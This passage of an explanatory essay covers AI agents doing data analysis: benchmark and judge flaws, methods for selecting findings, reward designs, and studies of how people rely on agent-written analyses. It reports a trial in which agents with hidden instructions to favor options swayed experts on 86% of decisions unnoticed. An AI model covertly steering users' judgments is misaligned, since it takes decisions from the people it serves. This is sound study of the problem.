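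The check on validity can also fail. When *DataSTORM* used InsightBench's original judge, Llama 3, the judge gave almost every finding 7 out of 10, the example score in its instructions, even when the finding clearly didn't match the reference. *DataSTORM* replaced the judge and then examined 20 reference insights that its system had only half matched. In 45% of these cases, the benchmark was at fault. For example, one reference insight was about printers, but the data didn't mention any.

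If benchmarks are part of the cause, models should have improved faster at answering set questions than at choosing what to investigate. Wang and colleagues' results broadly fit this. On DSBench, a set of exact-answer questions from spreadsheet competitions, the best earlier score they list is GPT-4o's 30%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 91% in 2026. On DDR-Bench's company accounts, where the model gets no question, the same model scored 62%. None of the four newer models they tested there matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's earlier score of 69%, though DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models had improved a lot on their predecessors.

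The comparison is rough, because the agents differed and the two benchmarks measure different things. Some evidence also points the other way. By October 2026, models scored almost as well for insightfulness as for completeness on DAComp, which does ask for advice. Developers may have responded to benchmarks like DAComp, or more capable models may be better at both.

It is well established that most benchmarks require description and rarely measure usefulness. This may be why models write lists, but nobody appears to have tested this by training otherwise identical models towards different benchmarks and comparing their reports.

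### Choosing plans before seeing the results

A language model produces text in order, so if it writes its report in one pass, it has to choose its first finding before it has written down the others, and it can't go back and delete a weak one. Human analysts usually produce far more results than they report, and choose among them after seeing them all. If models list figures because they lack a separate selection step, adding one should help, and careful selection should work better than random selection.

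Heuillet and Peddiraju tested the second prediction, although their system, CIPHER, selects plans rather than findings. It writes ten plans for analyzing the data, picks three or five of them, carries these out in parallel and combines the results. The researchers compared random selection with three other methods: choosing the plans that differed most from each other, taking a plan from each group of similar plans, and having a language model pick the plans that best suited the goal.

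No method was clearly better than random selection. Choosing the most different plans gained 0.44 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.93. Having a language model choose, which is closest to what a senior analyst does, gained 0.12 points overall but lost 0.04 on InsightBench.

Changing how the agent wrote its plans made more difference, but mainly on questions with exact answers. Using two differently worded prompts instead of one improved accuracy by 6.44 points on those questions and by 0.29 points on open-ended ones. The second prompt also imposed a fixed structure on the plan, which may have helped more than the varied wording. CIPHER's best low-cost configuration scored about the same as AgentPoirot on InsightBench, with 55.1% versus 54.1% using one model and 48.6% versus 49.8% using the other.

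These results are weaker evidence against selection than they appear. A plan to compare return rates by region doesn't show that South's rate has jumped, and CIPHER had to choose plans before there were results to show which ones mattered. The agent also received the benchmark's own exploratory questions, so it had less to choose. Its score was the share of the 428 reference insights that it found, so leaving out trivial insights couldn't raise any method's score. Heuillet and Peddiraju deliberately used cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and stronger ones might choose plans better.

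### Organizing the analysis around a thesis

DataSTORM selects findings after it has produced them. In each round, a planning agent generates several questions and another agent answers them by querying the database. The system keeps a limited number of findings, so a strong new one can replace a weak old one. After a few rounds it writes a thesis, a single claim that the report might support. It uses the thesis to choose its next questions and revises it as evidence comes in.

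On InsightBench, DataSTORM beat AgentPoirot by 14.8 points, and by 19.4 with a different judge. Both systems ran on GPT-5, but they differ in many other ways, so we can't credit the lead to selection alone.

A test on a database of armed conflicts better isolates the effect of the thesis. The researchers took 20 articles that experts had written from the database, had a language model turn each one into a list of criteria, and graded new reports on the same topics against those criteria. The full system's reports met 61.8% of them. On a sample of ten topics, removing the thesis step lowered the score by 13.5 points, while removing the automatic summary statistics lowered it by 5.4.

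This is the most direct evidence in these studies that selection changes what a model reports, but the sample was only ten topics and GPT-5 did the grading. The expert articles were also built around a main argument, so a system that looks for one had an advantage.

Ten people with an average of 13 years' experience in journalism then compared the reports without knowing which system had written them. They preferred DataSTORM's reports to those of OpenAI's Deep Research in 57.5% of comparisons. They preferred DataSTORM's reports to the experts' own articles in 47.5% of comparisons, and Deep Research's reports to those articles in 30%. With two reviewers for each topic, 47.5% is compatible with a tie, so a system from 2026 may have been about as good as experts at finding an angle. Of the seven qualities the reviewers rated, only originality differed significantly between the two systems,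 at 3.05 out of 5 for DataSTORM and 2.21 for Deep Research. But Deep Research ran on o3, an older model, which may account for some of the difference. Reviewers also found DataSTORM's reports harder to read.

A system that looks for support for a thesis may overlook evidence against it. Revising the thesis should reduce this risk, but DataSTORM derives its thesis from a database and then checks it largely against the same one. If the original pattern was noise, further queries on the same records may appear to confirm it.

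### Separate stages for exploring and testing

*InsightChain* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an analysis into four stages. In Explore, the model draws charts that give an overview of the data. In Focus, it picks one pattern to pursue. In Test, it checks the pattern statistically, and in Present, it draws a final chart and states the finding. The model runs code at every stage and sees the results of earlier stages.

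InsightChain, which links four prompts in a chain, scored 7.24 out of 10 on 35 test datasets, compared with 6.05 for a method that used four unlinked prompts. The difference was about the same with another model and on 135 datasets from other fields. In an example about malaria, the unlinked method produced a chart that showed the same value as 37% in the title and 54.9% on the label. InsightChain got the pattern right, though its chart was cluttered.

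The size of the gain is hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues also designed the score. Four of its five parts correspond to the four stages, so a system that follows the stages should do well on it. Two members of their team rated 97 analyses without seeing the scores and ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.88. But the researchers had deliberately made those analyses good, average or bad, which makes agreement easier. Three existing measures of chart quality found almost no difference between the two methods.

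Counting p-values avoids this problem. InsightChain reported an average of 1.13 p-values per analysis, compared with 0.26 for the unlinked method. Models evidently run more significance tests when their instructions include a testing stage. But InsightChain explores and tests on the same data, so it often tests a pattern because it looked striking. Its p-values will make chance patterns look more convincing than they are, unless it holds back part of the data for the Test stage.

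### Written lessons about charts

Agents may also list figures because they mostly look at printed numbers. Wang and colleagues gave an agent 200 questions and let it see either only printed output or only the charts it had drawn. It did about equally well overall, though charts were better for changes over time and anomalies, and text was better for looking up exact values. Yet when the models could choose, some drew hardly any charts.

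ChartMind tries to correct this with written lessons. An agent solved each training question five times, once freely, once mostly with text and three times with different types of chart. A language model labeled the important steps in each attempt as helpful, ineffective or harmful, and another turned the labels into advice about which calculations to run and when to draw a chart. The system accepted eight of 30 revisions to the advice, keeping only those that improved results on questions held back for checking.

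ChartMind's average gain of 3.07 points on DAComp came mostly from visualization, which rose by 7.5 points, and accuracy, which rose by 2.8. Insightfulness rose by only about 1.3 points, and it fell slightly for GPT-5.6 Luna. ChartMind has no separate step for choosing among findings, so these results are roughly consistent with the idea that selection needs its own remedy. They also mean that looking at charts isn't enough to stop a model from listing what they contain.

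### A reward that penalizes trivial findings

A more direct approach is to change what the model is rewarded for. The paper *Towards Autonomous Business Intelligence via Data-to-Insight Discovery Agent* describes AIDA, an agent that researchers at Alibaba trained to analyze the company's fast-delivery retail business. The agent can break down more than 200 measures, such as sales and clicks, in more than 100 ways. The researchers write that an analyst's goal is "not to list every data-supported fact" but to find the few factors with the largest effect.

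During training, a language model judges whether each finding AIDA reports concerns a key factor. A new finding that passes earns 1 point, a correction of an earlier mistake earns 0.7, and further support for an existing finding earns 0.5. AIDA loses 0.4 points for each number that doesn't appear in the data, and 2 points for a finding that the judge rejects, even if the finding is true.

Leaving aside the other rewards and penalties, a new finding that has a probability *p* of passing is worth reporting when

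> *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2 > 0

or when *p* is above two-thirds. A reward that only counted correct statements would encourage the agent to report every true one.

The researchers tested AIDA on 82 business questions against two agents that used a model four times its size but had no such training. AIDA overtook both after about 15 steps. At 50 steps, it had made up about 70% fewer numbers than the weaker of the two, and its count of rejected findings stayed low while theirs kept rising. It also beat a version trained only on examples. One rule kept AIDA from learning from steps that contained a rejected finding. When the researchers removed that rule, AIDA's rewards stopped improving and eventually declined.

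A reward can teach even a small model to leave out findings that a judge considers trivial. This makes it more believable that rewards caused the lists in the first place, but doesn't prove it. The result comes from one company's data, and AIDA was trained for much the same thing that the test measured.

The test also still rewards length. It adds a point for each valid finding and subtracts one for each invalid finding, and AIDA's total was still rising after 50 steps. Adding a finding improves the expected score whenever it is more likely than not to be judged valid, no matter how long the report already is. The score therefore doesn't help a manager who has time for only three findings choose which to read. Training could target that choice by scoring only the first three findings.

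## How people rely on model-written analyses

A manager who receives a model's findings and recommendation still has to decide whether to rely on them. Redoing the analysis would use up the time the model saved, so many readers will judge the model's version partly by how well it is written. This helps only if wrong analyses tend to be written less well than correct ones.

Suppose 70% of the analyses a manager receives are right, and that 90% of the right ones are clearly written but only 30% of the wrong ones. Among the clear ones, the share that are right is

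> (0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 87.5%

Clear writing may often be useful evidence that a human analyst is right, since people who are confused about their data tend to write confusingly. But if 70% of a model's analyses are right, and it writes 95% of them clearly whether they are right or wrong, then 70% of the clear ones are right too, and the clarity doesn't help a manager judge them. GPT-4 was close to this in 2023, when graders gave it full marks for fluency although 6% of its sentences were wrong. A stated sample size or measure is more informative, though it may also be wrong, as it was in some of the Codex scripts with extreme errors.

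Length can mislead readers too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) asked people to read a model's explanation and judge how likely its answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, but less so when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. The questions had known answers, so this is only indirect evidence about data analysis. Votes on *DSArena* suggest that better charts may have a similar effect.

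### The consultants' business case

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that tested this reliance with a recommendation that was either right or wrong. In the experiment, 373 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a large management consulting firm, received a case like those the firm uses in job interviews. They had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, and how to improve it. Their spreadsheet seemed complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

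One group worked without AI, a second could use GPT-4, and a third could use GPT-4 and received videos and documents on how to use it well. Graders who didn't know which brand was the right answer then rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Coherence, from 1 to 10 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
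| GPT-4 and guidance | 60.0% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

The consultants with AI worked faster and wrote more convincingly than those without it, but were wrong more often. Those who also received guidance did worst, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

GPT-4 made the wrong answers more persuasive too. Without AI, right answers averaged 6.0 for coherence and wrong ones 5.3. GPT-4 raised the score of a wrong answer by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points, to roughly 7. A chief executive would therefore probably have found a wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 more convincing than a right one written without it. Only 20 of the consultants without AI got the case wrong, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

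Accuracy dropped partly because Dell'Acqua and colleagues had designed the case, and revised it after trial runs, so that GPT-4 would struggle without a lot of human guidance. The drop therefore doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. On a separate set of 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, other BCG consultants completed 12% more of the tasks with AI, worked 25% faster and produced better answers. Still, most consultants working without AI solved the business case, so many of those who got it wrong with GPT-4 could probably have solved it alone.

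GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model would be much more likely to notice an important detail in a set of interview notes, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The coherence ratings are less outdated because they depended on what readers could detect without knowing the answer.

### A trial with randomly assigned advice

As models make fewer outright errors, more of an analyst's work consists of choosing between defensible options. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts still make these choices while the agent writes the code and does the calculations. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, three researchers working with Anthropic, tested this assumption in a randomized trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026).

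The 50 participants practised causal inference, the field of the 2016 statisticians' contest. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) that they all passed a test of the subject and that 65% had a postgraduate degree or more than six years' experience. The German site KIberblick adds in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less.

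Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. They analyzed synthetic data about a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service, which about 40% of them had joined. The board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it. It wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity. The participants therefore had to make four analytical decisions before giving their advice. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

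| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating cost |
| Comparison | Compare farms directly, adjusting for their differences | Compare how much the two groups of farms changed |
| Farms covered | All members | Only those that had joined |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production |
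| Recommendation | Extend the service | Stop it |

Each option could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change the advice. Suppose the service raised yield per hectare by 5% and operating costs per hectare by 4%. Yield per dollar would then rise by only about 1% (1.05 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.01). Under the board's rule, the 5% gain would justify extending the service and the 1% gain would justify stopping it, although both figures would be correct.

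For each of the five decisions, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, not to misrepresent the data, and to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it. None of the participants guessed that their agent had been instructed to favor one option.

Participants followed their agent's leaning on 86% of the analytical decisions, when 50% would be expected if the agent had no influence. They were about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent leaned towards it than when it leaned the other way (about 86% compared with 14%). The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on how they analyzed the data.

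Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. But in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of the first number or proposal in a discussion to shape what follows.

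*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports on a trial in which experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably change how much an AI agent influenced people. The trial had 50 participants, so it could have missed moderate differences.

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

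When an analyst repeats an argument, a method-based justification becomes less informative. The reader can still dispute the reason, but can no longer assume that the analyst came up with it or compared it with alternatives. The analyst may still have thought it through, since someone who weighed the options and was persuaded would repeat the argument too.

### The effect on the final advice

The agent's lean had a smaller and less certain effect on the recommendation itself. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favored it (p = 0.069; 95% interval roughly −1 to 35), so the true effect could be zero or large. The agent's lean also made participants an estimated 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this could easily be chance as well (p = 0.110).

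A weaker effect at this stage makes sense, because the board had supplied a threshold. An analyst who estimates a gain of 1% can hardly recommend extending the service, whichever option the agent favors. Participants could also suggest a compromise, such as a one-year trial.

However, the agent had already influenced the estimate. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the leans on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so the 82% is less certain than the 86%. An agent can change the advice by steering the choice of measure, even if it never argues for a particular recommendation.

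### Whether the choices were wrong

The trial doesn't show that participants chose badly. The researchers picked pairs of options that a competent analyst could defend, so the agent couldn't lead anyone away from a correct answer. If yield per hectare and yield per dollar are equally good measures, an analyst loses nothing by accepting a sensible argument for either. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, which gave them another reason to accept suggestions. A fictional client also gave them less reason to argue than a real one would.

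The agents may even have improved the work. Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without AI, and six of them (55%) produced analyses with serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 6% of the analyses done with AI. The analysts without AI also took longer, with a median time of 90 minutes compared with 65. In the BCG study, by contrast, people with AI made more mistakes, and the difference fits the improvement in models since 2023. But the group without AI was small, and its members may have differed from the other analysts to begin with, since they chose not to use AI.

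More seriously, the board would believe that the advice rested on an expert's judgment when it depended on a coin flip. Outside the experiment, the advice depends on the model's own tendencies instead. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

Shared leans also weaken second opinions. Suppose the board hires two analysts whose agents have the same leans, and each analyst follows each lean 86% of the time. They will agree on any one decision 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time, compared with 50% if each had chosen at random. If the four decisions are independent, they will agree on all four 33% of the time instead of 6%. The board would naturally take their agreement as support for the method. This could happen on a larger scale, since GPT-5.2 kept making the same choices about stock-index trades where human teams varied.

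Anthropic reports that among quantitative social scientists, 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists use coding agents, compared with 6% or less in public health, education and communication. Junior researchers are the most likely to use them. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs do so at least weekly, more than twice the share of tenured professors.

### When the model recommends

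A model that only lists figures leaves most of these decisions to its reader. If it reports that yield rose 5% per hectare and 1% per dollar, the board has to decide which figure matters, and may not notice that they lead to different advice. A model that picks yield per hectare and recommends extending the service saves the board some work, but it also decides what productivity means. Better selection and clearer advice leave less for the reader to judge, which makes it more important to know which choices the model made.

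An agent could make a recommendation and still show the analytic choices behind it. Four decisions with two options each give 16 combinations, and an agent can run all of them in minutes. If 15 of them put the gain above 4%, the board can go ahead without settling what productivity means. If only eight do, the board has to choose a definition, and further calculation on the same data won't settle which one is right. Some combinations may be more sensible than others, so the count is only a starting point.

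*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) generalizes this idea by proposing an *m-value*, the probability that a plausible analysis of the data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. Unlike a p-value, which describes how much chance could change the data, it describes how much the analyst's choices could change the result. The researchers estimate it by having AI agents analyze the same data many times and log every choice. If only six of 200 analyses of the cooperative's data found a gain of 5% or more, a reported gain of 5% would have an m-value of 3%.

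A low m-value is a warning, but it doesn't refute a result, because the best method may be one that few agents choose. The estimate also depends on the agents trying a realistic range of methods. If they rarely use a method that many human analysts prefer, that method's results will look more unusual than they are.

The same study shows why reading the finished report isn't enough to judge an analysis. Its agents analyzed an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already studied, and reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of teams with different ideologies. The agents' reports reached opposing conclusions, yet 78% of the reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts, and 86% passed an AI review of their methods. Most of the analyses were defensible, so the reviewers had little to object to, and they couldn't see the other analyses that the agent might have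 reported.

### What analysts want to check

The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists, who described what they want to verify when agents do research for them. According to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, someone who delegates a data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results are reproducible. These checks would catch an agent that invented its output or read the wrong table, but they would not have caught the leans in the farming trial, where a participant could know the method, have the right file and reproduce the result exactly.

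To question a choice, the reader needs to see the assumption behind it. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system that separates an argument into parts using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme. The *claim* is the conclusion, and the *grounds* are the evidence for it. The *warrant* is the rule, often unstated, that makes the evidence relevant, and the *backing* supports that rule. A *qualifier* limits the claim, and a *rebuttal* states when it may not hold.

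For the courier shop, the claim might be that South should go back to its old courier, and the grounds might be that returns rose from 5% to 8% after the switch. The warrant is that if returns rise after a change of courier, the new courier caused the rise. An owner can accept the figures and still reject the warrant, perhaps because the shop started selling a new line of shoes in the same week. A bulleted list of figures contains only grounds, so she has no stated warrant to reject.

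In GroundWork, the model can propose changes to the working argument, but they take effect only when a person accepts them. Vink and colleagues tried the system with four experts, from consulting, product development, law and immunology. GroundWork works on documents rather than tables of data. The study explored how experts used it, so it doesn't show whether laying out an argument this way leads to better decisions. People can also get into the habit of accepting each proposal. Participants in the farming trial could reject their agent's suggestions too.

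### Exploring the data oneself

A reader who has only seen the agent's report may not know what to ask about it. In *Exploratory Data Analysis Can't Be Automated Away*, Au (2026), who writes a newsletter for people who work with data, argues that analysts still have to look through the data themselves. Au's main reasons are that whether a value looks strange depends on what the analyst means to do with it, and that people often think of a question only after stumbling on something, such as two columns that seem to move together.

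For example, the shop's owner might scroll through the returns and see that many came back unopened. That would suggest late delivery rather than damage or poor fit, and she could ask the agent how many of the returned parcels had arrived late. She wouldn't have thought to ask this if she had seen only a return rate of 8%.

Au accepts that someone could in theory write down all the context a model needs, including pending decisions and how each column came about, but thinks this would take enormous effort and still leave things out. Au also reports watching Claude build an elaborate set of tests around an assumption that didn't fit the data, then admit the mistake when questioned.

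This is one practitioner's experience, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Meta's agent took ten minutes to find a metric that was counting activity twice, which is the sort of quirk Au looks for by eye. Newer models also explore better than older ones, although their scores on DDR-Bench are well short of perfect. The argument about learning is stronger because it doesn't depend on models being bad at exploration. Even if an agent explored perfectly, its user would miss the chance to discover new questions unless the agent showed what it found along the way.

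A pattern that the owner notices by eye while looking through data needs testing on fresh data, just like one that an agent finds. Au's argument leaves out this drawback.

### A worked checking procedure

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent whether South should keep its new courier, and receives this report:

> I recommend switching back to South's old courier. Returns rose from 5% to 8% after the switch, which costs $3,600 a month. North's return rate is even higher, at 10%. South's returns are worst for Monday deliveries, at 9.5%.

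Before reading an agent's analysis, a reader could write down which way she leans and why, as KIberblick advises, so that the agent's view isn't the first one she considers.

**Which decision could each finding change?** The rise in South's returns could change which courier South uses. North's rate can't affect that choice, because North has a different courier. The Monday figure might affect the delivery schedule, but nobody is deciding that now. She can therefore ignore the North and Monday findings when choosing South's courier.

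**How large is chance variation?** South's rise is far too large to be chance, as the earlier calculation showed. The evidence for a Monday effect is much weaker. Suppose Monday had 76 returns on 800 orders (9.5%), while the other five delivery days averaged 7.8%. Chance would produce a gap at least that large on any given day about 9% of the time, so the probability that at least one of the six delivery days would show such a gap is roughly 1 − 0.91⁶, or 43%.

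The owner should also ask how many comparisons the agent made. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that anyone can replay an agent's search, unlike a person's. She could shuffle the delivery days among the orders, as researchers have done in tests on random data, and rerun the agent, repeating this 100 times. If it reports a bad day in 40 of those runs, the Monday finding is weak evidence of a real problem.

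**Which alternative method did the agent reject?** The report compares this month with last month. The owner asks for the best case for another baseline, and the agent suggests the same month a year earlier, when South's return rate was 7% because many customers were returning Christmas gifts. Using that baseline lowers the estimated cost of the extra returns to $1,200. The owner should have the agent run the alternative, because an agent can give a plausible reason for rejecting a method it never tried.

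By the agent's own figures, its advice reverses if the old courier charges over 60 cents more per parcel than the new one. The owner knows that it charges 80 cents more, which wasn't in the data. If $20 is the full cost of a return, she should keep the new courier, even though every figure in the report was correct. The choice of baseline doesn't change this, because the alternative baseline lowers the break-even difference to 20 cents.

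Only one of these checks has much direct testing behind it.

| Check | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision each finding could change | Reasoning | It follows from the value of information. Hsu and Tan's readers did slightly better with summaries built around a decision, but a program had chosen the sentences. |
| How large chance variation is | Partly tested | The statistics are standard. In Liu's experiment, an instruction to allow for every test almost eliminated agents' false alarms, but they also missed more real signals. |
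| Which alternative the agent rejected | Reasoning | Herdagdelen and colleagues showed how strongly people follow a one-sided case. They suggest that agents argue for both options or ask for the user's view first, but didn't test either remedy. |
| What would reverse the advice | Reasoning | The break-even arithmetic is sound if the costs are right. No trial has measured whether asking for it improves decisions. |

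Owners who use an agent regularly could put the questions in its standing instructions. Turner similarly suggests having the agent state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. This saves time, but the agent could then present its alternatives as selectively as its findings, so the owner should still choose some alternatives herself.

The farming task would be a good test of the whole procedure. Researchers could repeat the trial with the same hidden leans and have half of the analysts answer the four questions in writing before submitting their advice. If the questions work, those analysts should follow the agent's lean on clearly fewer than 86% of their decisions, or at least tell the board which choices could have gone the other way.
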